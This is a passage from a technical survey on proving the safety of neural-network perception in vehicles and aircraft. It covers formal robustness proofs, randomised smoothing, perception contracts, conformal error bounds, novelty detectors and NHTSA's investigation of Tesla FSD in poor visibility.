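Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 40 synthetic images of a runway at Reykjavík's domestic airport, seen in clear weather from an approaching aircraft between 0.6 and 2 kilometres away. They reduced the images to 256 by 256 pixels. Their network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers. It always returns exactly one box, so it can't miss a runway or report a second one, and the proofs cover only the box's position.

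They considered noise of up to 0.002 that varies freely from pixel to pixel, brightness shifts of up to 0.02, and contrast changes of up to 0.1. The table shows the share of images for which they proved an IoU of at least 0.5. Both columns use linear bounds for the network.

| Change to the image | Proved with plain intervals for IoU | Proved with corner cases |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
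| Noise 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

(The percentages for noise and brightness correspond to 36 images, perhaps because the network was already wrong on the other four. Those for contrast fit neither 36 nor 40.)

Using the corner cases makes far more proofs succeed and adds almost no computing time. With interval arithmetic for the network itself, the proofs failed for every runway image at the noise levels in the table, and for every brightness and contrast change.

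The ranges are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the step between neighbouring grey levels in a 256-level camera image is about 0.004. Noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of that step, and even at that level the method certified little more than a quarter of the images. The proofs also tended to fail when the aircraft was far away and the runway looked small in the image. For a stop sign, the comparable distance would be around 80 metres.

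Adding a second network can shrink the range further. In one proposed landing system, a second network finds the runway's corners inside the box. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with published proofs for such a network. Their own network tolerated noise of 0.0002 on every image, but the corner-finding network tolerated only 0.00000001, so the guarantee for the pair holds only up to the smaller value.

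### How large a detector the tools can handle

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verification tools on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools, run on hardware of equal cost, on up to 25 sets of problems. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

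One set concerns object detection with a version of YOLOv2, an older member of the YOLO family, in which a much smaller network replaces the main part and the input is only 52 by 52 pixels. At that size, a sign 20 pixels wide in a 1,000-pixel-wide image would be about one pixel wide. The network outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, 845 in all, and the property holds if at least one of them still detects the object with enough confidence. The property doesn't limit false boxes elsewhere in the image, and it applies to the raw output, before duplicate boxes are discarded.

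Another set uses classifiers for German traffic signs. The classifiers take images 30 to 64 pixels across, already cropped to the sign. The whole set tests three networks on three images each.

The next edition, held in Lisbon in 2026, aimed to compare the best current methods on scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Scale is still an obstacle for detectors. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, describes the existing work on formally verifying them as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets".

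Both the size of the network and the number of inputs that vary limit what can be proved. The 2025 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change.

Verifiers can have bugs. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave wrong or unsupported answers. One of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling and is not claimed to be sound. The organizers also found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. When they accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth, the number of tools with wrong or unsupported answers rose from three to five. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had none under either rule.

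LeCates and Wu note that leading tools' guarantees hold only up to rounding errors. Developers can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger limit, such as an IoU of 0.51 where the contract requires 0.50. They also need to verify the version of the network that the car runs, because compressing the weights to fit an on-board chip produces a different function.

The method itself can also contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports soundness faults in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers. Its own certifier is formally verified but handles only fully connected networks, which are simpler than detectors. Kaulen and colleagues say that, in the long term, tools should output proofs that a separate program can check.

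### Keypoints on a parked aircraft

Luo and Liu verify a network that finds 23 points on a parked aircraft, such as the tips of its wings. A second step uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the camera. Earlier work checked each point separately, which is stricter than necessary because the position depends on all the points together. Luo and Liu instead set one joint limit on the points' errors and use a solver to search for a violation. If none exists within the calculated bounds, the limit is proved to hold.

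Their input sets are more realistic than pixel noise. They pasted people and vehicles into photographs and verified the network on every blend of each original with up to four edited versions. The images were 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows the share of photographs for which they proved that the points stay within the limit and, in brackets, the share that passed a test on 100 random blends. The loosest tolerance permits errors of 10 degrees in rotation, 4 metres sideways or vertically, and 20 metres in distance.

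| Tolerance | One object, not touching the aircraft | Four objects, overlapping it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.5% (100%) | 51.6% (100%) |
| Half | 99.0% (100%) | 46.8% (100%) |
| One fifth | 71.6% (100%) | 20.9% (89.0%) |
| One tenth | 10.3% (88.7%) | 1.9% (67.9%) |

The true share of robust photographs lies between the two figures, because the random test can miss failures and the proof can fail even when the network is robust. At the strictest tolerance with one object, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 89%. Even this tolerance permits a distance error of 2 metres, more than the 1.2 metres allowed for a stop sign.

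The proofs cover the keypoints, while the limits on position follow from them only by a linear approximation. The blends also leave out some possible scenes. Blending a photograph of a mechanic beside the wing equally with one without the mechanic produces an image of a half-transparent mechanic. The proof covers that image, but not one of the same mechanic standing a metre to the left.

### Certificates from added noise

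In randomised smoothing, developers add random noise to many copies of an image, run the detector on each copy and take the median of the results. For boxes, they take the median of each coordinate, a method that Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Randomised smoothing works for detectors of any size because it doesn't require analysing the network's neurons.

The certificate is possible because adding noise limits how far a change to the image can move the median. If the change is smaller than the typical size of the noise, the noisy copies before and after it largely overlap. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. If it equals σ, the standard deviation of the noise, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the results for the original image's noisy copies. For example, if these percentiles put the left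 edge of a stop sign at 98 and 103 pixels, no change of size σ can move the median edge outside that range.

The budget D applies to the whole image. With σ = 0.25, one pixel value may change by a quarter of the full range if no other value changes. If every value in a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels changes by the same amount, each may change by only 0.0002, or a twentieth of a grey level.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed detector, so the car must process many noisy copies of every frame. At 100 copies per frame and ten frames per second, the network must run 1,000 times per second. The percentiles are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

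### Certified fusion of camera and lidar

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extend smoothing to detectors that combine a camera with lidar. They add separate noise to the image and to the lidar points, and combine the changes in both:

√((image change ÷ image noise)² + (lidar change ÷ lidar noise)²)

If the image changes by 0.6 times its noise and the lidar points by 0.8 times theirs, the combined change is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the 16th and 84th percentiles are again the limits.

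Huang and colleagues certify a network against physical changes in a driving simulator, where the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees either way or its distance varies between 10 and 15 metres. They simulated the scene at closely spaced angles and distances, 0.1 degrees apart for rotation, and used smoothing to cover the gaps. This requires that the sensor data between two neighbouring steps differ no more than the data at the steps themselves. They checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

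The table shows the share of 62 scenes in which the detector was certified, with 95% confidence, to always find the car with a confidence score of at least 0.8, or to always place it with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Turning: found | Turning: placed | Distance: found | Distance: placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
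| CLOCs (both) | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion makes detectors more robust. For CLOCs, this holds for the position of the car. But the camera alone did better than CLOCs at finding a turning car, and better than FocalsConv when the distance varied. To be useful, a detector must both find the car and place it well. For CLOCs and a turning car, the separate figures for finding and placing are consistent with anywhere from 3% to 50% of scenes meeting both conditions.

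A certified share of 0% can again mean "not proved". When the distance varied, SECOND's smoothed boxes were well placed in 81% of scenes, even in the worst cases a search found. Smoothing also made one detector, CLOCs, worse. With rotations of up to 20 degrees, the ordinary version found the car in every scene even at the worst angle tested, while the smoothed version did so in only half.

### Images that nobody chose

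All these proofs start from chosen images or scenes. A proof that the detector finds one sign despite slight noise does not apply to another sign, which may have a different background or a bent edge.

Statistics can partly fill this gap. If the developers draw signs at random and attempt a proof for each, each sign is one trial in the binomial calculation. If the proof succeeds for all 59 of 59 random signs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the detector is robust, within the tested range, for at least 95% of such signs. The 36 runway images all show one airport in clear weather, so they don't support a similar claim about other runways. If they had been a random sample of approaches, certifying 35 of them would have shown with the same confidence that at least 87% of approaches could be certified.

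The other objection is that a range of pixel noise is not an operational design domain. Even thin fog, with a haze level of 0.5, can change a dark pixel by up to 0.5, several hundred times as much as the noise in the runway proofs. Developers can't solve this by extending the noise range to 0.5, because the set of allowed images would then include a plain grey one. No detector could find the sign in that image, so the property would be false.

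### Proofs over distances and angles

We can answer this objection by describing the input set by its physical causes. Fog changes all pixels together, so a filter with one setting can represent it, and the verifier has to cover only the images produced by varying that setting. In the runway tests, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of images for brightness shifts of 0.006, which change every pixel equally, but only 75% for independent pixel noise a tenth as large (0.0006).

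Developers can also place a model of the camera and scene in front of the network. The combined function takes quantities such as distance and angle as input, and the verifier checks it over ranges of those quantities. The 2025 competition included several problems of this kind. In one, a generator network takes a vehicle's distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces an image of the vehicle. The verifier then checks whether another network estimates the correct distance from that image.

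Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. Whether these include real scenes must be tested empirically, as with synthetic rain, and a generator trained without images of snow cannot produce snow. The images in the competition were also at most 64 by 64 pixels.

A geometric camera model avoids the learned generator but can make the provable range very small. Another competition problem moves a camera through a detailed 3D scan of a room, by no more than about a hundredth of a millimetre either way. If each proof covered only that range, about 0.02 mm in total, it would take about a million proofs to cover the distances between 60 and 80 metres from a stop sign, for one sign at one angle in one kind of light. The range is this small partly because the problem gives each pixel its own range of values, which allows combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

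In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) calculate the camera's pose (its position and orientation) from the known shape of a target, such as a stop sign, without using a learned detector. They divide all possible poses into small regions and, for each region, calculate in advance an outline that contains every view of the target from that region. When an image arrives, the method discards every region whose outline does not fit the image, then uses the target's corners to narrow down the rest. If the method's assumptions hold, the true pose is always among the remaining poses.

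For 100 simulated views of a runway, the remaining set always contained the true pose and averaged less than 1% of the possible range. The set also contained the true pose for all 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign taken by an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full frames. For these images, it averaged 5.5% of the possible range, or 1.2% with some of the image noise removed.

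This comes closer to the 1.2-metre requirement than a bound on IoU does, because the result is a set of positions in space. But the method assumes that the target is the only object in view, that it is clearly visible and that the camera always captures its edges. It also assumes a limit on how many pixels noise alters, which the researchers set by experiment. A branch across the sign would break these assumptions, and fog could too. In the real images the sign was at most 1.5 metres away, and each calculation took two to three seconds. A car at 72 km/h travels at least 40 metres in that time.

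## Proving system safety from a measured error bound

Proofs about the network itself cover few realistic images, because the verifier has to follow every permitted image through millions of calculations. A perception contract avoids this step. Engineers measure how far the perception function's estimates are from the truth, then prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as no estimate is off by more than that. Nautilus compares this to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph, so a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 mph below the limit never speeds.

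Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed the method, and *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) sets out its theory. The weakest assumption for the taxiing aircraft came from the controller and the aircraft alone, but a perception contract must also fit the errors that a particular network makes.

### Conformance and correctness

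Let x be the true state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, and e the environment, such as light and fog. The perception function returns an estimate o(x, e). The contract is a map M that gives, for each true state, a set M(x) of possible estimates. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state x and environment e in the stated ranges, o(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: the vehicle meets its safety requirement whichever estimates from these sets it receives.

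Suppose a car at 72 km/h needs 60 metres to stop, and brakes as soon as the estimated distance to a stop sign is 70 metres or less. Let M(x) contain all estimates within 10% of the true distance. The estimate then falls to 70 metres by the time the sign is 63.6 metres away. The car travels at most another 2 metres before the next frame, so it stops in time. If M(x) included estimates with errors of up to 20%, the car might not brake until it was 58 metres from the sign, and the proof would fail.

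Engineers can prove correctness because they have equations for the controller and the vehicle's movement. They can only test the network's conformance because, as Astorga and colleagues explain, nobody has a formal specification of which images belong to which true state.

Together, the two conditions imply safety. The vehicle starts in a state that the proof covers. Its first estimate is in M(x), so its next state is also covered, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Conformance must therefore hold in every state the vehicle can reach. Engineers don't know these states exactly beforehand, but they can use a larger set that contains all of them.

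Larger sets M(x) are easier for a network to conform to, but they make safety harder to prove. If M(x) contained every conceivable estimate, any network would conform, but no useful safety property would follow. The permitted error can also vary with the state. For example, a lane-keeping system can tolerate a larger error in the middle of the lane than at its edge.

### Learning the sets from samples

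In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) learn M from data. Each set is a ball whose centre and radius depend on the true state. The user chooses the required conformance, the margin ε and the error probability δ.

1. Calculate the number of samples from Hoeffding's bound: n = −ln(δ) ÷ (2ε²).
2. Draw n combinations of state and environment from a chosen distribution, and run the perception function on each.
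3. Fit the centre by ordinary regression, which predicts the typical estimate for each true state. If the function always places the runway slightly too far to the left, the centre moves to the left as well.
4. Measure how far each estimate is from its centre, and fit the radius by quantile regression.

For a target of 91%, quantile regression penalizes an estimate outside the ball about ten times as much as one equally far inside its edge, so the best fit leaves about 9% of the samples outside. Ordinary regression would make the radius follow the average distance, which would leave many estimates outside.

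This procedure has a statistical flaw. Hoeffding's bound applies to a contract fixed before the test, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance. The effect may be small with tens of thousands of samples and a simple radius function. Developers can avoid it by measuring conformance on fresh samples.

### Shrinking the environment until the proof succeeds

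A contract that covers every kind of light and weather may need such large balls that the correctness proof fails. The algorithm DaRePC, from the same paper, then gives up part of the environment. It starts with all the initial states and environments of interest, learns a contract and calculates every state the vehicle could reach under it. There are three possible outcomes:

- All reachable states meet the requirement at all times. The algorithm accepts the contract and the remaining environments.
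- At some time, all reachable states violate the requirement. The algorithm reports these initial states and environments as a counterexample.
- Some reachable states violate it and others do not. The algorithm splits the initial states into smaller groups, removes environments where the estimates are poor, and learns a new contract.

The set of environments shrinks towards a nominal one, such as clear daylight, in which the system is known to work from at least one initial state. Li and colleagues prove that the search ends if the balls shrink to the actual estimates as the environments approach the nominal one, and if the system meets or violates its requirement by some margin. The proof also assumes that every estimate conforms, so a reported counterexample is certain only if this holds.

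### Landing an aircraft in changing light

The main case study is a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. Its reference path starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that narrow towards the runway.

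The environment has two parameters, the strength of the ambient light (0.2 to 1.2) and the angle of the sun to the runway (−0.1 to 0.6 radians). Li and colleagues required 90% conformance, with a margin of 1% and an error probability of 0.1%. Meeting these requirements takes about 34,000 samples, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm accepted a set of environments in which 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed.

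They then simulated 30 landings in randomly chosen accepted environments, and all 30 were safe. Of ten landings in rejected environments, eight violated the requirement and two were safe. The algorithm rejects environments in which it can't prove safety, so some of those may be harmless.

The algorithm removed much of the range below an ambient light of 0.6 from the accepted set, as an engineer might have guessed. Unexpectedly, it also removed a region with almost nominal ambient light (0.95 to 1.1) and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees), where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. With the sun at the same angles and an ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, perception worked well because the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

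The assumptions in this study came from the trained model's behaviour. An engineer writing them by hand might have required an ambient light of at least 0.6, which would have admitted the glare and excluded usable conditions. The study's assumptions are still in simulator settings, so someone would have to convert them into measurable light levels before an operator could use them.

A second experiment started from a wider range of positions, with heights from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. This time the algorithm returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from the reported states and environments violated the requirement.

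### A drone flying through gates

In the second study, a drone flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of a laboratory, with varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive to these conditions that Li and colleagues lowered the required conformance to 70%. After 23 refinements, the algorithm accepted a small region around clear, bright conditions.

| | Landing | Drone |
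|---|---|---|
| Required conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs, accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs, rejected environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The drone fits the theory less well than the aircraft because its position estimate comes from a particle filter, which combines the current image with earlier ones. The filter can therefore give different estimates for the same position in the same fog, depending on how the drone got there, but the contract treats the estimate as a function of only the current state and environment. Li and colleagues allowed for this by sampling along the planned route, so the contract depends on that route.

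### Why 90% conformance is not enough for the proof

The safety proof requires every estimate to conform, but the landing test was designed to show only that at least 90% do, so the test can't establish the guarantee for the whole system. The proof doesn't cover a landing with even one estimate outside its set, because that estimate could be wrong by any amount.

The gap is large because each simulated landing involved about 1,000 estimates (30 landings produced about 30,000). If each estimate independently had a 90% chance of conforming, the chance that all 1,000 conformed would be about 10⁻⁴⁶. Even at the 98.6% measured during the landings, it would be about one in a million.

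Errors probably cluster, as misses of the same sign do, which could raise the share of fully conforming landings to as much as 90%.

One of the 30 landings left the calculated set of reachable states, which could not have happened with full conformance, but all 30 stayed inside the safety boxes. A single bad estimate probably moves an aircraft very little before better ones correct its course, but the proof does not use this. The direct evidence of safety is the 30 successful simulations, which show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 9.5% of such landings fail.

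Li and colleagues say the landing that left the set did so because the perception function conformed imperfectly. They correctly state that the system is safe if the perception function conforms, but their introduction also says that the system is "proven to satisfy the requirement" in the accepted environments, without stating this condition. Păsăreanu and colleagues had already cautioned in 2018 that replacing the proof for one component with testing gives only empirical guarantees.

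A later version of the method has the same gap, because its definition requires every estimate to conform while the learning algorithm aims for a chosen percentage. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired path that must keep falling until the aircraft is close to it. They found accepted environments for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

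### Bounding the error over a whole run

The most direct fix is to apply the probability to whole runs instead of single estimates. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) record the largest perception error in each complete run, then use conformal prediction to find a bound that the error will stay within throughout a new run with a probability of, for example, 95%. A run can leave the calculated reachable states only if its error exceeds the bound at least once, so the system stays inside them for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%.

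Bounding the error at each step separately would also work, but the bounds would be very loose. For all 90 steps' bounds to hold together with 95% probability, each would have to hold with 99.94% probability, so that the failure probabilities add up to no more than 5%.

Geng and colleagues tightened the bounds by dividing the states into regions. Blurred images may cause larger errors in some regions than in others, so each region gets its own bound and a share of the 5%. They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from deliberately blurred images. Of 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, they used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing.

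With seven regions, 95.2% of the test runs stayed within the bounds throughout, close to the 95% target. The widths of the reachable sets summed to 4.36 over all steps, compared with 5.51 for the best method that varied the bound by time. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48 because the verifier has to follow a separate branch whenever the car might be in more than one region.

For an aircraft, one unproven landing in 20 is far too many. To reach one in 10,000, this method would need at least 9,999 calibration runs, and with exactly that many, the bound would be the largest error in any of them. The correctness proof might fail with a bound that large. Engineers could instead try to prove that the aircraft tolerates a few arbitrary estimates in a row, and measure how often longer sequences of bad estimates occur.

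### Which states the samples come from

Measured conformance depends on how the engineers chose the samples. In both of Li and colleagues' studies, conformance was higher during simulated runs than on the samples used for learning, but this is not guaranteed. If conformance is 92.4%, the other 7.6% of the samples could all lie in one region where every estimate is wrong. A gust of wind could push the aircraft into that region and keep it there.

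Changing the controller also changes the states, so Geng and colleagues require all runs to come from the controller that the system will use. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, point out that applying a calibration can also invalidate it. Suppose engineers drive a robot through furnished rooms, measure the errors in its predicted boxes around chairs, and enlarge the boxes to cover those errors. The planner then takes wider turns, so the camera sees the chairs from positions that the calibration did not include.

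Dixit and colleagues solve this by taking the worst error over a fixed set of many positions in each room, regardless of the route the robot would choose, and counting each room as one trial. The guarantee then holds for any safe planner, provided new rooms resemble the calibration rooms, the obstacles don't move, and the positions are dense enough.

They compared this with a baseline that averages the errors over positions. In simulation, the baseline exceeded its permitted rate of missed obstacles at every level they tried. They then tested a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of real chairs, with a target of 85% safe runs. The new method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres on each side and was safe in 90% of runs. The baseline enlarged them by only 0.02 metres and hit a chair in half. (With three failures in 30 runs, the new method's true failure rate could still be as high as 24%, so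 the hardware test alone does not confirm the 85%.)

### Deriving the error bound from geometry

If engineers could prove the error bound, they would not have to rely on sampling. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) prove such a bound for flat objects of known shape, including a stop sign. They use the sign's shape and the camera's focal length to calculate the ideal black-and-white image for any camera position. They then train a network on these images and derive an error bound that also applies to positions between the training examples.

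The limit allows for some wrong pixels anywhere in the image. It grows with the number of wrong pixels multiplied by the network's sensitivity to changes in its input. For images within this allowance, the proof establishes conformance, and the safety argument has no statistical gap. But the sign must be fully visible, and a large object in front of it or a general change in the light can exceed the allowance. Engineers still have to measure how often that happens on the road, so the safety argument still depends partly on statistics.

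### Inverting the contract while driving

A perception contract starts from the true state, which the car doesn't know while driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore inverts it. Given an estimate y, the inverse contract returns every true state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), an earlier paper in this line of work, trained a network to output such a set as an ellipsoid. The training penalized large ellipsoids because an ellipsoid containing every state would always be correct but useless to a controller.

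*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* instead uses a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, and queries it repeatedly to obtain a set of possible states. The car acts as if it were in the riskiest of these states, such as the one that places it closest to the car ahead or to the edge of the lane. This preserves safety if the true state is always in the set and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

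The researchers tested cruise control with lane keeping in the driving simulator CARLA. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the actual networks, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception. It was up to 4.6% slower in clear weather, where it needed no correction.

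The researchers traced the 12 remaining failures to cases where the true state was outside the calculated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the correction has the same gap as the landing proof.

The number of failures also varied by controller. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. The training data came from drives with a single safe controller. The other controllers may have brought the car into states that were rare in that data, which would be another way the result depends on the samples.

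Inversion is better suited to inaccurate estimates than to missed objects. If the stop-sign detector reports no sign, the states that could have produced this output include one where it missed a sign. A car that always acted on the riskiest possibility would brake on every empty road. It would need another source of information, such as a map of sign positions, to rule out a missed sign.

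## Whether the assumptions hold in operation

Tests and proofs done before release apply only while the contract's assumptions hold, as do conformal margins and inverted contracts. The car, its operator or its manufacturer therefore has to keep checking the assumptions after release, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Means of checking | Example of an assumption | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
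| Map and position | The car is on an approved road | The map may be out of date |
| Dedicated sensor | Visibility is at least 200 metres | The sensor measures the air around the car, not around the sign |
| Image quality | The frame is sharp and bright enough | A sharp frame may show an unfamiliar sign |
| Novelty detector | The scene resembles the training data | Unfamiliar scenes may be harmless, and familiar ones may not be |
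| None while driving | Nothing in view looks like a stop sign to the network except stop signs | Engineers can find violations only afterwards, in recordings |

A system often checks only the assumptions that are easy to check itself. The software in Uber's automated test cars, for example, would engage only on a mapped route, but the human operator had to judge whether rain or snow was too heavy for it. One of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the US National Transportation Safety Board describes the system in its crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

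Maps can also be part of a defect. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in 2024, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) listed the map as well as the driving software.

### How a novelty detector works

A novelty detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. One common design uses the network's learned features:

1. Compute the features of all training images, their average μ, and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together.
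2. For a new image with features z, calculate its distance from the average: d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).
3. Choose a threshold that, for example, only 5% of ordinary held-out images exceed.
4. Raise an alarm when a new image exceeds it.

With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 16 has a distance of 3.

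Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common novel images are, so an operator can't work out from it how many alarms will be false.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose the novelty detector raises an alarm on 95% of approaches to a stop sign in fog thicker than the contract allows, and on 5% of all other approaches. The stop-sign detector misses 40% of signs in such fog and 2% otherwise. The table shows 10,000 approaches on an ordinary route and on a foggy coast, assuming that alarms and misses are independent within each condition.

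| | Ordinary route | Foggy coast |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches in thick fog | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 1,900 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 83% |
| Thick fog without an alarm | 5 | 100 |
| Signs missed, all approaches | 238 | 960 |
| Signs missed without an alarm | 190 | 192 |
| Miss rate when there is no alarm | 2.0% | 2.5% |

On the ordinary route, five in six alarms are false, and the car would slow down unnecessarily on 495 approaches. A driver or engineer who sees mostly false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more thick fog. On the coast, a much smaller share of the same novelty detector's alarms are false, but it misses 20 times as many foggy approaches.

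On the ordinary route, the detector misses 190 signs without an alarm, 188 of them in conditions the contract allows. Checking the assumptions cannot prevent these 188 misses, because the assumptions hold. Preventing them requires a better detector or a second source of information.

The table suggests that engineers can write a more practical contract by replacing the assumption "visibility is at least 200 metres" with "the novelty detector raises no alarm", which the car can test on every frame. They then measure the miss rate on approaches without an alarm. That rate still depends on how common thick fog is. The safety case also has to state how often alarms take the car outside the contract, which is 5.9% of approaches on the ordinary route and 23% on the coast.

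False alarms are also more frequent than the table suggests, because the rate applies to each frame. At ten frames per second, a 5% rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, and one per hour would require a rate of 1 in 36,000 frames. As with false stop signs, requiring an alarm in most frames over several seconds removes scattered false alarms, but not those caused by a street that is unusual but harmless.

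### Whether the alarm comes when the detector fails

An alarm for unfamiliar images can go off when the sign detector is working well and fail to go off when it misses a sign. A stop sign beside a circus tent may look very unusual but be easy to detect, while the detector may miss a faded sign on an ordinary street without triggering the alarm. Fog can hide a sign so completely that the frame resembles an empty road. A useful test therefore runs the sign detector and the alarm on labelled recordings and measures the share of missed signs for which the alarm came early enough to slow the car.

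Results from 2026 give little reason to rely on such alarms alone. The weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog, and the uncertainty score in Patel and Jung's test hardly changed in rain, even though errors increased. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that uncertainty estimates can flag doubtful outputs but give no deterministic guarantee.

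How a system responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, discarded unfamiliar detections, which reduced false detections but made the system miss more pedestrians. If a stop-sign detection is unfamiliar, keeping it and slowing the car would be safer than discarding it.

### Tesla's check for poor visibility

The best-documented failures of such a check on public roads concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives under human supervision. FSD senses the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when camera visibility was inadequate and warn the driver.

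The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. When it closed the first phase in March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to recognize common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further similar crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

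Here the assumption of adequate visibility did not hold, and the check meant to detect this also failed. The perception function then missed a vehicle, but the miss would not have violated a contract that covered only good visibility. It is unclear whether the training data contained too little glare, fog or dust. Tesla estimated that a later update to the check might have affected three of the nine crashes, so better detection of poor visibility may not be enough.

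Nine crashes can't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the check worked. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks for the missing information, including the check's counts of correct and wrong decisions, its thresholds, the number of training examples showing fog, glare and dust, and the conditions it cannot recognize. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, since a correct warning doesn't help if the driver doesn't notice it.

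NHTSA also quotes a public statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this matches the system's design. A driver who believes the statement has no reason to take over in fog.

The investigation is now an "engineering analysis", and NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The latest step in the file is NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, which gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. The extension did not cover the question about training data and error counts, so that answer was still due on 12 August.

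### Pairing the network with a simpler detector

Instead of predicting when the network will fail, engineers can pair it with a simpler component that they are able to verify. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design of this kind, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in lidar data. Under stated conditions, it is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies:

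y ≥ k × x + b

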